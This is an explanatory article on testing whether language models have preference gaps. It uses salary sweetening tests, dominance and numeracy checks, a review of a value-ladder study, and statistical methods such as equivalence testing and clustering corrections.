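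Haiku's contradictory answers about the tax support the first explanation. A model that valued clean water consistently shouldn't give $1,650 as its limit and then recommend paying $3,000. The ratings also support this explanation, because they became almost proportional to the money once a model was given all the sums together. The models could evidently tell the sums apart but had trouble judging how large one was on its own.

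Alexander and Kling also argue that the model's role matters. A person who would pay less for a policy that delivers strictly more may just have unusual values or limited attention, but an adviser who recommends this to someone else has made a mistake. The argument works for a model advising a job applicant, but it has less force when the tester asks the model which job it would prefer for itself.

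The results from the gambles support the second explanation. GPT-5 nano gave similar ratings to very different sums, yet it almost always chose the option worth more, so it must have read the sums well enough to compare them. Its flat ratings probably reflect how it uses a rating scale. A coarse preference is also not irrational. Many people would treat £42,000 and £42,500 as the same salary when choosing a career, even though they would take the higher one if the jobs were otherwise identical.

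GPT-5 nano's choices suggest that poor numeracy is unlikely to explain its ratings, while Haiku's votes could come from poor numeracy, a habit of agreeing or the order of the answers. To decide between these explanations for a particular model, the tester needs a task with a known right answer that uses the same amounts and format as the preference test.

If the model doesn't prefer A+ to A, the sweetening test fails, whether the model misread the salaries or its preference is too coarse to register the raise. Writing the salary more clearly would address a misreading, while a coarse preference would require a larger raise.

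A coarse preference would also violate an assumption of the small-improvement argument, that if A and B are equally good, and B and C are equally good, then so are A and C. A model might show no preference between £42,000 and £42,500, or between £42,500 and £43,000, and so on up to £60,000, yet clearly prefer £60,000 to £42,000.

The three checks below look for these problems. The studies above include tests similar to the dominance check and the series of growing sweeteners, but the job-offer versions of both are untested proposals, as is the stated-rule task.

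### The dominance check

A dominance check asks the model to choose between A+ and A, where A+ is better in one respect and worse in none. For the job offers, the tester could proceed as follows:

1. Describe the same scheduling post at two similar hospitals, one paying £42,500 and the other £42,000.
2. Ask the question from the preference test, such as "Which job would you choose?", rather than which job pays more.
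3. Run the prompt many times in both orders, each time in a new conversation.
4. Repeat the procedure with both posts paying £42,000, to see whether the model favours one position.

The last step matters because most models favour one position when the options are identical. When *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* offered two identical investments, nine of the twelve models gave one label more than 95% of the choice probability on average.

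The paper corrects for this by averaging the log-odds from the two orders. The log-odds of a choice with probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), so they are zero for an even choice. Suppose the model chooses the better-paid post 95% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. The log-odds are 2.94 and 0.41, and their average of 1.67 corresponds to a corrected share of about 84%. The correction assumes that coming first adds the same amount to either post's log-odds.

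A model that reliably chooses the £42,500 post has read the raise correctly and treats more money as better, as the sweetening test requires. The corrected share, about 84%, is also the rough benchmark for the main test, where an indifferent model should choose the £42,500 hospital job over the museum job about as often.

The benchmark is probably too high, because the salary is the only important difference between the two hospital posts. A model that would overlook £500 among differences in duties, hours and travel is unlikely to miss it here. The tester could make the check more realistic by wording the two descriptions differently, for example with "fixed hours" in one and "a regular timetable" in the other, and swapping the wordings between runs. The check also presents the two salaries side by side, so it doesn't show how the model responds when it sees only one.

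If the model fails, the tester should not report a preference gap from that sweetener. The model may have misread the raise or given it no weight. The comparison probe from the previous section can help distinguish the two. If the model correctly identifies the higher salary but doesn't choose the better-paid post, it probably gave the money no weight.

### A series of growing sweeteners

A single raise can't show whether the model ignores salaries altogether or only small differences between them. A series of growing sweeteners can:

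1. Keep the museum's salary at £42,000 and raise the hospital's by £500, £1,000, £2,000, £4,000, £8,000, £16,000 and £32,000. All the salaries then have five digits.
2. Ask about each raise in separate conversations and in both orders.
3. Plot the hospital's share of choices against the size of the raise.
4. Do the same with raises for the museum.

The largest raise should be big enough to settle the choice for almost any applicant who cares about money. Alexander and Kling stopped at $3,000, and some models' votes never fell below half, so the researchers couldn't estimate how much those models would recommend paying.

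| Hospital's share as the raise grows | Likely explanation | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Never changes | Salary does not affect the choice in this prompt | Whether the model misreads salaries, gives them no weight or always names the same job |
| Rises steadily from the start | The model weighs salaries | Whether there is a gap too narrow for the series to detect |
| Stays level, then rises | A preference gap about as wide as the level stretch | Whether the model merely treats similar salaries as the same |
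| Jumps or falls at particular salaries | The model responds to particular numerals | Which feature of the numeral matters |

A weak but steady response to salary can look flat over small raises. Suppose a £500 raise moves the hospital's share from 50% to 52%, and the log-odds grow with the ratio between the salaries. The next four raises would then give shares of about 54%, 58%, 65% and 76%. With 100 runs of each prompt, the tester could not reliably distinguish 52%, 54% or 58% from 50%, and might mistakenly report a gap about £2,000 wide.

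Medium-sized raises are best for distinguishing a steady response from a gap. In this example, the expected share at £4,000 is 65% if the response is steady and 50% if the gap is wider than £4,000. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 174 runs of each prompt, compared with 9,800 at £500. The tester should also examine the shares before fitting a standard logistic curve, because the curve assumes a steady response and would hide a range where the share stays level.

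The results of Han and colleagues suggest another control. The tester can raise both salaries, for instance from £42,000 to £58,000, keeping them equal, and see whether the choice changes. If it does, the size of the numbers may be affecting the choice. But a better-paid applicant might reasonably care more about interesting work, so the control is more informative when the prompt states how much the applicant cares about it.

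A model can respond to a large raise and still miss a small one. If the hospital's share rises only when the raise reaches £16,000, the model evidently uses salaries in some way, but it might still treat £42,000 and £42,500 as the same. The tester can repeat the dominance check at each step to see which raises the model treats as improvements.

### The stated-rule task

In the stated-rule task, the tester shows the model the same two jobs and gives it a rule for scoring them. The model therefore doesn't need a preference of its own, and the tester knows the right answer.

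1. Add a scoring rule to the job descriptions. For example, each job gets two points for every £500 of salary above £40,000, the hospital gets three points for fixed hours, and the museum gets four points for travel.
2. Ask which job has the higher score, using the same answer format as in the preference test.
3. Choose salaries so that a £500 raise changes the right answer.
4. Change the points for travel in some prompts, so that the better-paid job is sometimes the wrong answer.

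The museum pays £42,000 in every row of this table.

| Hospital's salary | Points for travel | Hospital's score | Museum's score | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £42,000 | 4 | 11 | 12 | Museum |
| £42,500 | 4 | 13 | 12 | Hospital |
| £42,500 | 6 | 13 | 14 | Museum |
| £43,000 | 6 | 15 | 14 | Hospital |

A model that always picks the higher salary would get the third row wrong, and one that always names the hospital would get half the rows wrong. As in the comparison probe, the tester should also vary the order of the jobs and which job gets the raise.

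The rule has to determine a single right answer. Han and colleagues told their models to minimise their total penalty, but in a repeated game the best way to do that depends on the other player, so we can't tell from a change in behaviour whether a particular choice was an error.

A model that passes can read the salary, combine it with the other features and turn the result into a choice. If its choice doesn't change in the preference test, with the same amounts and settings, poor numeracy is unlikely to be the reason. But the model passes by following a rule that requires it to use the salary, so passing doesn't show that it considers the salary when choosing freely.

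Failure is harder to interpret because, with reasoning mode off, a model may read both salaries correctly and still get the sums wrong. The tester can then try a rule that needs no arithmetic, such as "choose the job with the higher salary, or the museum if the salaries are equal". A model that fails the scoring rule but follows the simpler one probably has trouble with the arithmetic rather than with reading the salaries.

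*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* ran a related experiment that trained the rule into the model instead of stating it in the prompt. It trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B to choose investments by a formula that subtracts a penalty for risk from the expected return. The penalty's strength was 0.0001 in one version and 0.0045 in the other. On investments the models had not seen in training, their choices implied strengths of 0.000087 and 0.00456.

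Both versions also responded to payoffs much more strongly than the original model, so the original's weak response was not a fixed limit on what a model of that size can do with numbers. The experiment can't show whether the original model read the amounts well but gave them little weight, because the training may also have improved its reading. A rule in the prompt avoids this problem because it leaves the model unchanged.

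## A published test that checked the ordering first: value ladders

Ajayi and colleagues ran a large experiment that closely resembles a sweetening test and includes a dominance check. They wrote better and worse versions of 100 statements, checked that language models could tell which version was better, and then tested whether the improvements affected the models' choices. The models almost always ranked two versions correctly, but their choices often moved the wrong way when a statement improved.

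The experiment mostly varied quality rather than amounts, so it can't measure how often models misread numbers, but it shows how to pair a preference test with an ordering check and how hard the results can be to interpret.

### The claim under test

The statements came from an earlier study, *Utility Engineering*, in which Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argued that language models have coherent values, and that larger models have more coherent ones. They gave 23 models forced choices between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or seeing global poverty fall by 10%. They asked about each pair in both orders, usually ten times.

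They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², chosen to fit the model's answers as well as possible. The predicted probability of choosing x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Here Φ converts the difference in utility into a probability using the normal distribution. The formula predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples contained a preference cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x.

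Mazeika and colleagues mention that an agent may have "preferential gaps", but their method can't detect them. It places every outcome on a single scale, so it treats two outcomes as equally good when each is chosen over the other half the time.

One example from Mazeika and colleagues comes close to a sweetening test. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever option came first. It chose the money when the sum rose to $10,000 and the car when the sum fell to $1,000. They concluded that GPT-4o was indifferent between $3,000 and the car, but a preference gap from $1,500 to $8,000 would produce the same answers. Offering $3,100 would have been more informative, because an indifferent model should take the money.

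### Building the ladders

Ajayi and colleagues turned each statement into a value ladder of seven tiers. The original statement was the fourth tier, with three worse versions below it and three better ones above. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the new versions, and human reviewers then marked 35 ladders for revision.

In an example ladder the team published, the original statement is that a human is happy for ten minutes. The lowest tier describes "a faint flicker of contentment", and the highest describes happiness more intense than anything the person has felt before. The feeling lasts ten minutes in every tier, so only its intensity changes.

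The researchers wanted to vary quality rather than quantity. They told Opus that replacing a poor generator with an excellent one was a good variation, and that replacing one generator with five was a bad variation. They also left out 92 outcomes in categories that they could strengthen only by changing a quantity, and later dropped 19 more, including 17 cash sums from $1 to $100 million. A test with a numerical sweetener would use these excluded outcomes.

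This process produced 146 ladders, which the researchers audited with another model, GPT-5.5. They kept the 100 ladders that passed all three checks.

| Check by GPT-5.5 | Requirement | Ladders kept |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between every pair of tiers, in both orders | At least 95% of answers correct | 123 |
| Judge ten times whether each step changes only the intended property | Fewer than four of the six steps strongly suspect | 124 |
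| Rank all seven tiers at once | Exactly the intended order | 109 |

Only nine ladders clearly passed the second check, but the researchers also kept 115 with inconclusive results. Some of the final ladders may therefore change more than one property at a time, which could give a model a sensible reason to choose a higher tier less often.

### What the models chose

The experiment covered ten models, six of them with reasoning mode both on and off, for a total of 16 configurations. It consisted of two tests.

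In the ordering check, the model chose between two tiers of the same ladder. In the main test, it chose between one tier and a fixed alternative, such as saving an alligator from death. The researchers compared every tier with the same 30 alternatives, using ten trials in each order. Each configuration produced 3,000 curves showing how often the model chose the ladder statement as its tier rose.

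A curve was strictly monotonic if the model's share of choices for the statement never fell from one tier to the next. The researchers also used the Jonckheere–Terpstra test to look for an overall upward trend. The table shows results for some configurations.

| Model | Reasoning | Tiers ordered correctly | Curves that never fall | Curves with a significant upward trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | On | 98.2% | 80.1% | 58.0% |
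| Claude Opus 4.6 | Off | 98.8% | 76.0% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | On | 99.4% | 58.6% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Off | 99.0% | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | On | 99.2% | 74.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Off | 98.4% | 54.1% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | On | 98.5% | 58.2% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | Off | 95.8% | 25.3% | 86.1% |
| GLM-4.5 base | Off | Not tested | 10.1% | 87.4% |
| Average of all configurations tested | | 97.3% | 59.5% | 77.2% |

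GLM-4.5 base, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, was run only on the main test. On that test, it had the lowest share of curves that never fell, and Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest.

Reasoning mode raised that share by 17 to 33 percentage points in the three GPT-5.4 models. The smallest, Nano, scored higher with reasoning than the full-size GPT-5.4 did without it. Reasoning added only about four points for Opus 4.6 and two for Nemotron 3 Super, and it lowered the score of GLM-4.5's hybrid version from 79.5% to 70.7%.

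The tiers affected the models' choices. The researchers fitted a regression to 80% of the comparisons for each ladder and used it to predict the rest. In about 95% of cases, the true tier numbers gave significantly better predictions than shuffled ones.

### What the ordering check rules out

If a model chooses a statement less often after an improvement, it may not recognise the new version as better. The ordering check makes this unlikely to be the general explanation. The check covered every configuration except GLM-4.5 base, whereas the audit showed only that GPT-5.5 could order the tiers. It supports the small-improvement argument's premise that the agent prefers A+ to A.

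The check used the same wording as the main test, asking which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer. This makes it a better guide to the model's choices than asking which person is happier would be. But the model saw both tiers together in the check and only one in the main test.

A model can probably compare two tiers with each other more easily than it can weigh either against an alligator's life. It can see that "notably strong happiness" is better than "mild, low-key happiness" by comparing the adjectives, but weighing one of them against the alligator's life requires it to judge how much that degree of happiness matters. It may value both tiers about equally, and small differences in wording could then decide the choice. The same problem arises in the salary test when the museum offers a flat instead of a salary.

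### Do the falling curves show incoherent values?

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that the models' values are much less coherent than Mazeika and colleagues claimed. They contrast the 97.3% accuracy on tier order with the 59.5% of curves that never fell. But these figures are based on different standards. The first is an average over single questions, while for the second, a curve fails if any of its six steps goes down.

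An equally strict ordering check would pass a ladder only if the model answered all 42 questions about it correctly, which happened for 817 of 1,500 ladders, or 54%. If all six steps of a curve were equally likely to hold and independent of one another, a 59.5% pass rate for curves would correspond to about 92% of steps holding. Either calculation removes much of the contrast.

Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 ordered 70 of the 100 ladders perfectly, but only 41.3% of its curves never fell. Nemotron 3 Super with reasoning ordered only 20 ladders perfectly, but 74.0% of its curves never fell. A model's skill at ordering tiers was therefore a poor guide to how consistently its choices followed the order.

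#### Small dips and flat curves

A curve can fail without revealing a preference cycle. Suppose a model chooses the fourth tier over the alligator 95% of the time and the fifth tier over the alligator 90% of the time. The curve falls, but the model still prefers both tiers to the alligator. A cycle would require it to prefer the lower tier to the alligator and the alligator to the higher tier.

A flat curve, however, always passes with a perfect score, even though the model isn't responding to the improvements. If a model always saves the alligator, its curve stays at 0%. If it always names the first option, its curve stays at 50%, because the researchers average the results from the two orders.

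This matters for Opus 4.6, whose average curves were notably flat. With reasoning on, 80.1% of its curves never fell but only 58.0% had a significant upward trend, so at least 22% passed the test without one. Reasoning also reduced the share of curves with a significant trend in all three GPT-5.4 models, so some of their apparent gain in coherence may have come from curves becoming flatter.

The GLM base model's score has the opposite problem. The researchers calculated its choices from its internal probabilities, which rarely produce exact ties. Other models often chose the same option in every trial, which can produce ties between tiers, and a tie counts as a pass. Even a tiny dip would make one of the base model's curves fail, which may explain why only 10.1% of them passed although 87.4% had a significant upward trend.

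#### Twenty trials or two?

The researchers set the temperature to 0, so the twenty trials for each pair provide little more information than two trials, one in each order. If one wording happens to change the answer in one order, all ten trials in that order change together and the curve moves by 50 percentage points.

The trend test treats the twenty trials as independent, so it will find too many significant results, and the 77.2% figure is probably too high.

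Wording may also have affected the example ladder. When GLM-4.5's hybrid version chose between the happiness statements and the alligator, its curve fell from the third tier to the fourth and again from the sixth to the seventh. The fourth tier is the original statement, which is short and plain, while the versions written by Opus are longer and more vivid. A model that favoured detailed descriptions could choose the third tier more often than the fourth without valuing mild happiness more.

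#### Several orderings in one model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, offer another explanation for inconsistent choices. They asked seven open models to compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and isotope half-lives. After controlling for the wording and order of the options, they still found more inconsistency than random variation around a single ranking could explain. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking did.

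Most of the models were also inconsistent when comparing cities, even though those comparisons had right answers. DeepSeek-R1 14B seemed to combine several rankings of 50 cities by population. Its main ranking put Denver 41st, while two others, which together accounted for 41% of its choices, put Denver third.

Confusion about facts can also produce a pattern that looks like conflicting values. The prompts named the cities without giving their populations, so these mistakes came from gaps in knowledge rather than misread numbers. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that errors linked across comparisons could produce much the same pattern as a mixture of rankings.

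Ajayi and colleagues argue that their results can't be mere noise, because the failures clustered in some subjects. Without reasoning, 68% of curves about life and species never fell, compared with 40% for religion and 38% for personal freedom. But life and species had only four ladders, religion had one, and personal freedom had three, so a few awkward ladders could account for the difference.

### Reversals and preference gaps

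A falling curve differs from the unchanged choice that testers look for in a sweetening test. Suppose a model prefers the third tier of happiness to saving the alligator, and the fourth tier to the third. Transitivity then requires it to prefer the fourth tier to saving the alligator, even if it has preference gaps elsewhere. If it chooses to save the alligator instead, its preferences are intransitive or an error has affected its answers.

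A preference gap between the alligator and the fourth tier would instead keep the curve flat for a stretch, then make it rise once the happiness is great enough to decide the choice.

Strict monotonicity is a poor way to find such a stretch, because the same gap could make a model fail or pass. If a gap covered all seven tiers and the model picked at random each time, with 20 independent trials per tier, chance variation would make the curve fall somewhere about 99.8% of the time, and the model would look incoherent. If the model instead always named the first option, as GPT-4o did with the car, the curve would be flat and would pass.

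Researchers looking for gaps in this experiment would need to find curves that stay near 50% over several tiers that the model orders correctly. A curve that stays near 0% or 100% is less informative, because the alternative may be much better or much worse than every tier. Even a flat stretch near 50% could reflect a habit of naming one position, or tiers that seem equally good when the model sees them alone.

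### What a numerical version would need

As of early December 2026, no published sweetening test appears to combine a numerical sweetener with a separate numeracy probe. Several studies include parts of such a test. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* varied numerical returns and risks, and checked choices between better and worse investments, but none of its six rationality tests is a numeracy probe.

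*Cash or Comfort?* (2025) offered six models between €0.10 and €1,000 to accept inconveniences such as pain or a long walk. It estimated a price for each inconvenience by assuming that acceptance rises with the amount. To detect misread amounts, a tester has to check that assumption.

*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) found that some models favoured higher prices after seeing examples of expensive choices. The paper treats these results as a failure of the method rather than as real preferences. Without a numeracy probe, it is hard to tell whether these models misread the prices, copied the examples or took a high price as a sign of quality.

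A salary version of the value ladder could start with seven hospital salaries from £40,500 to £43,500, in steps of £500. The correct order is known, so the tester doesn't need another model to audit the ladder. The tester would still need to give the tested model a dominance check on neighbouring salaries and a numeracy probe.

The alternatives should be jobs that the model chooses about half the time against the hospital post at £42,000. Ajayi and colleagues used the same 30 alternatives for every ladder, and some were probably far better or worse than all seven tiers. A pilot run could identify suitable jobs. The tester would then have to repeat the £42,000 comparison in the main test, because some jobs will have been chosen about half the time in the pilot by chance.

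Testing several wordings with sampling turned on would provide more independent evidence than repeating runs at temperature 0. The results should show how much the hospital's share changes between tiers, with a margin of error, and should separate flat curves near 50% from those near 0% or 100%. They should also show accuracy on neighbouring salaries separately, because easy comparisons such as £40,500 against £43,500 would raise the average.

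The tester could also run a ladder in words, with pay ranging from "well below the usual rate" to "well above the usual rate". This would show whether the model responds to better pay when it has no figures to read. But these descriptions don't give exact amounts, so only the salary ladder could measure a preference gap in pounds.

Such a test can be inexpensive. Ajayi and colleagues spent about $2,750 on the whole experiment, and their most expensive configuration, Opus 4.6 with reasoning, cost about $9 per ladder. With 30 alternatives and 20 answers for each pair, one salary ladder would give 600 answers per tier. If those answers were independent and split almost evenly between the two options, the tester would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about eight percentage points between two tiers.

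## Deciding between a numeracy error and a preference gap

When a £500 raise leaves a model's choice unchanged, the tester has to read the results of the checks together to find out why, because the possible causes differ in the pattern they produce across the checks and no single result can identify the cause.

In the table below, a model passes a check if it meets a standard the tester set beforehand, such as 95% correct answers. The checks use the same amounts as the small sweetener. The last two columns describe the change in the hospital's share of choices.

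| Verdict | Comparison probe | Dominance check | Stated-rule task | Rewriting control | Small sweetener | Large sweetener |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading error | Fails | Fails | Fails | Choice may or may not change | No shift, or a shift the wrong way | Often a shift |
| Scale insensitivity | Passes | Fails | Passes | No change | No shift | Little or no shift |
| Sensitivity to notation | Passes in some formats only | Passes in some formats only | Passes in some formats only | Choice changes | Depends on the format | May depend on the format |
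| Too few samples | Passes | Passes | Passes | No clear change | Too uncertain to interpret | Clear shift |
| Candidate preference gap | Passes | Passes | Passes | No change | Close to zero, within a preset margin | Clear shift |

The table combines the reasoning behind the separate checks, and no study has tested it as a whole.

### Verdicts that remain ambiguous

A model that misreads the raise may also have a preference gap, meaning it cannot rank the two jobs. A tester who finds a reading error should therefore report that the test was uninformative, not that the model was indifferent.

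Some models will fail the comparison probe but pass the dominance check and the stated-rule task. Yuchi and colleagues found that a model can hold the right ranking internally and still name the wrong number. The two passes should then count for more than the failure, because both require the model to use the amount in a choice.

A model that passes the comparison probe but fails the dominance check may give no weight to pay, or may ignore only small differences in it. Larger raises can help separate these cases, but they don't always have larger effects. Marks and Vollberg, for example, collected ratings that were nearly flat.

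A candidate preference gap may have other explanations. The model's preferences may be intransitive, or a habit of choosing the option in one position may be hiding the effect of the raise. Suppose an indifferent model chooses the hospital 96% of the time when it comes first and 4% when it comes second, for an average of 50%. A raise that would lift the hospital's share to 80% without this habit multiplies the odds by four. Applied to the two orders, that gives about 99% and 14%, so the average rises only to 57%. Reporting the two orders separately would reveal the position habit.

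Asking the model whether it can rank the jobs is unlikely to help. Hosseini and colleagues asked two models about bundles of items that could not be ranked from another agent's stated preferences. The models almost never answered "can't decide", although they correctly answered every matched question that had a definite answer.

Putting A, A+ and B in one prompt to save runs is also risky. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found that adding a clearly worse third investment could change how strongly a model preferred one of the other two.

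### Two models with identical choices

The following data are invented. Two models choose between the hospital and the museum, with 400 runs of each prompt.

| Invented data | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the hospital at £42,000 | 52% | 52% |
| Chose the hospital at £42,500 | 53% | 53% |
| Comparison probe, 400 answers | 61% | 99.5% |
| Dominance check, share choosing A+ | Not run | 80% |
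| Other checks | Not run | All passed |

Both models shifted by one percentage point. A reader who saw only the choices would have to draw the same conclusion about both.

For Model 1, the correction factor derived earlier is 2 × 0.61 − 1 = 0.22. Dividing the observed shift by 0.22 gives a corrected shift of about 0.05. The division also magnifies the uncertainty, so the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.27 to 0.36.

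That interval includes zero, the shift expected under a preference gap. It also includes 0.30, the shift expected if an indifferent model went from choosing the raised option 50% of the time to 80%. With a factor of 0.22, reading errors would reduce a true shift of 0.30 to about 0.07, which 400 runs cannot reliably distinguish from zero. Model 1's data are therefore not enough to draw a conclusion about its preferences.

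For Model 2, the factor is 0.99, so the correction changes almost nothing. The model reads the salaries and prefers the better-paid of two similar posts. Its true shift may be close to zero, or 400 runs may have been too few to measure it.

### Equivalence testing

A conventional significance test of Model 2's shift gives a p-value of 0.78. These data would be unsurprising if the true shift were zero, but also if it were 0.05, so the test does not show that the raise had no effect.

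This mistake is common. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them had drawn that conclusion from a non-significant result.

No test can show that a shift is exactly zero. An equivalence test can show that it is too small to matter. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, describe the usual method, called two one-sided tests:

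1. Before collecting data, choose a margin Δ, the smallest shift that would matter.
2. Test the hypothesis that the true shift is −Δ or lower.
3. Test the hypothesis that the true shift is Δ or higher.
4. If the data reject both at the 5% level, conclude that the shift lies between −Δ and Δ.

The tester can get the same answer by checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and Δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test allows a 5% chance of error in one direction.

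Suppose the tester fixed a margin of ±0.05 for Model 2 in advance. The second row shows the result if the shares stayed the same with 2,000 runs of each prompt.

| Runs per prompt | 90% interval | p-value against −0.05 | p-value against 0.05 | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | −0.05 to 0.07 | 0.045 | 0.13 | Inconclusive |
| 2,000 | −0.02 to 0.04 | Below 0.001 | 0.006 | Equivalent within ±0.05 |

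With 400 runs, the verdict is too few samples. With 2,000, it is a candidate preference gap.

The smaller test could not have succeeded while the models' choices stayed near an even split, because its 90% interval extends about 0.058 on each side of the estimate, which is wider than the margin. Lakens's sample-size table gives 1,713 runs of each prompt for a margin of ±0.05 and 429 for ±0.10, assuming an 80% chance of success when the true shift is zero. For Model 1, the factor of 0.22 would raise the 1,713 to about 35,000, so improving how the model reads the salaries would take far fewer resources than adding runs.

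A shift can also be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. With 20,000 runs of each prompt, a shift of 0.01 would just reach significance at the 5% level but would be much smaller than the shift an indifferent model should show.

#### Choosing the margin

Tomek and colleagues suggest asking for the smallest difference that would still support the theory. Here the rival theory is indifference, and the dominance check roughly indicates what it predicts. Model 2 chose A+ over A 80% of the time, so if it were indifferent, the raise should shift its choices by about 0.30. The differences between the jobs might reduce the raise's influence, but even a fifth of that shift would be 0.06, outside the margin.

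The same margin would be useless if the model had chosen A+ over A only 55% of the time. An indifferent model would then shift by about 0.05 at most, and the test could not distinguish it from a model with a preference gap. The tester would need a narrower margin or a larger sweetener.

Researchers already use such margins with language models. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set a margin of five percentage points because the differences it considered important were 30 to 48 points. It then repeated the test at three and seven points. Only the three-point margin makes the test harder, because equivalence at one margin implies equivalence at any wider one, as *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) points out. Model 2 would fail at ±0.03 even with 2,000 runs.

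A tester who chooses the margin after seeing the data can always find one wide enough to show equivalence. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates margins from its data but calls them exclusion bounds rather than proof of equivalence. If a bound is too wide to be useful, the paper treats the result as inconclusive. The tester with 400 runs could likewise report that the data exclude shifts of about 0.07 or more.

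#### Likelihood ratios

*Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) recommends likelihood ratios and Bayes factors for testing whether an effect is absent altogether. A likelihood ratio compares how well two specific hypotheses predict the data. With 400 runs, Model 2's results are about 2.6 times as likely if the true shift is zero as if it is 0.06. With 2,000 runs and the same shares, they are about 120 times as likely. The ratio depends on the size of the alternative shift, so the tester should take that value from the dominance check too.

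### Repeated use of the same items

These calculations assume that each run is independent, but a tester usually has a limited set of items, each with its own salaries and wording, and runs each one many times.

Answers to the same item tend to agree, especially at temperature 0, the setting that Ajayi and colleagues used. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard formula for the resulting loss of information, called the design effect:

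design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of answers per item and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same item. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 20 answers per item and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 10.5, so 400 answers estimate a single share about as precisely as 38 independent answers would.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) calculates that treating each answer as independent in one of its experiments would have inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold. In one of its analyses, it also groups paraphrases of a question with the original. A tester should likewise group prompts that use the same salaries and differ only in how they describe the duties.

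When the same items appear with and without the raise, the simplest method is to calculate the shift for each item and average the shifts. Differences in how attractive the items are then cancel out. The standard error comes from how much the shifts vary between items.

Suppose Model 2's 2,000 runs of each prompt came from 50 items, each run 40 times with the raise and 40 times without it. If the raise had the same true effect on every item, the 90% interval would still be about −0.02 to 0.04. But if the true effects varied across items with a standard deviation of 0.20, it would widen to about −0.04 to 0.06, and Model 2 would no longer pass the equivalence test. More runs of the same 50 items would barely help, because the uncertainty would come from having only 50 items.

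Such variation could also mean that the model is reading the raise as a gain in some items and a cut in others.

Another method is the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples of whole items, with all their answers, and recalculates the result each time. *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library that does this. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which adjust for how strongly the answers within a group agree. These methods can give overly narrow intervals when there are few groups, and *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50. For smaller data sets, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) favours a Bayesian model that gives each group its own success rate.

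### Dropping items or correcting for error

If a model misreads some items, the tester can drop them or keep everything and correct the result.

#### Dropping

Dropping answers is simple, but it can bias the result if the sweetener affects which ones remain. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, analyse a similar practice in experiments with people. Researchers often show participants one of several texts, ask a question to check that they understood it, and exclude those who answer wrongly. This can bias the result by any amount in either direction, even if the failure rate is the same in every group, because different kinds of people may fail in each.

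One study repeated an experiment on public support for a nuclear strike with 2,733 participants. The texts gave a nuclear weapon a 90% chance of success and a conventional one 90%, 70% or 45%. When the researchers excluded people who failed the check, support for the nuclear strike rose steadily as the conventional weapon became less effective. In the full sample, support was nearly the same at 70% and 45%. Many of the excluded participants had seen the drop to 70% as a large one, so their answers to the check also helped to explain their choices.

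A tester running a sweetening test in reasoning mode might likewise keep only the runs in which the model's written steps state both salaries correctly. This selection could create a shift or hide a gap. The raise makes the salaries differ, which may make the model more likely to mention them, so the remaining runs may be those in which the model gave pay the most weight.

Aronow and colleagues show that exclusion is safe when the check comes before the treatment. The closest equivalent here is to run the comparison probe separately, choose the items before the preference test, and drop each rejected item from both the sweetened and unsweetened prompts. The two sets of choices then cover the same items.

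The result still applies only to items that the model reads well, and some items may pass by luck. If the tester asks about each item four times and the model guesses at random, one item in 16 will get four correct answers. Out of 200 items that the model can't read, about 12 would pass. Running the probe again on the items that passed would identify most of these.

#### Correcting

Correction keeps all the items but requires accurate error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) corrects the scores that language models give as judges. Its method divides by Youden's J, which corresponds to the factor of 0.22 for Model 1. The confidence interval accounts for uncertainty in both the error rates and the scores.

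In the example, the uncertainty in Model 1's probe accuracy adds little to the ±0.32, because the observed shift is close to zero. But with 400 probe answers, the model's true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 56%, which would reduce the factor to about 0.12 and widen the interval to more than ±0.5.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found that this kind of correction badly magnified small errors even at a factor of about 0.44, twice Model 1's. When the factor is low, Fiedler advises treating every estimate with more caution rather than just switching correction methods.

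A correction also assumes that the error rates from the probe apply to the choices. Resampling can account for sampling error, but it can't test that assumption. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) resampled whole papers 10,000 times, each time drawing new values for the judge's error rates and applying the correction. A tester could do the same by resampling job items and drawing new values for probe accuracy. The paper applied error rates measured on AI-written reviews to comparisons between human reviewers, and describes this as an untested assumption.

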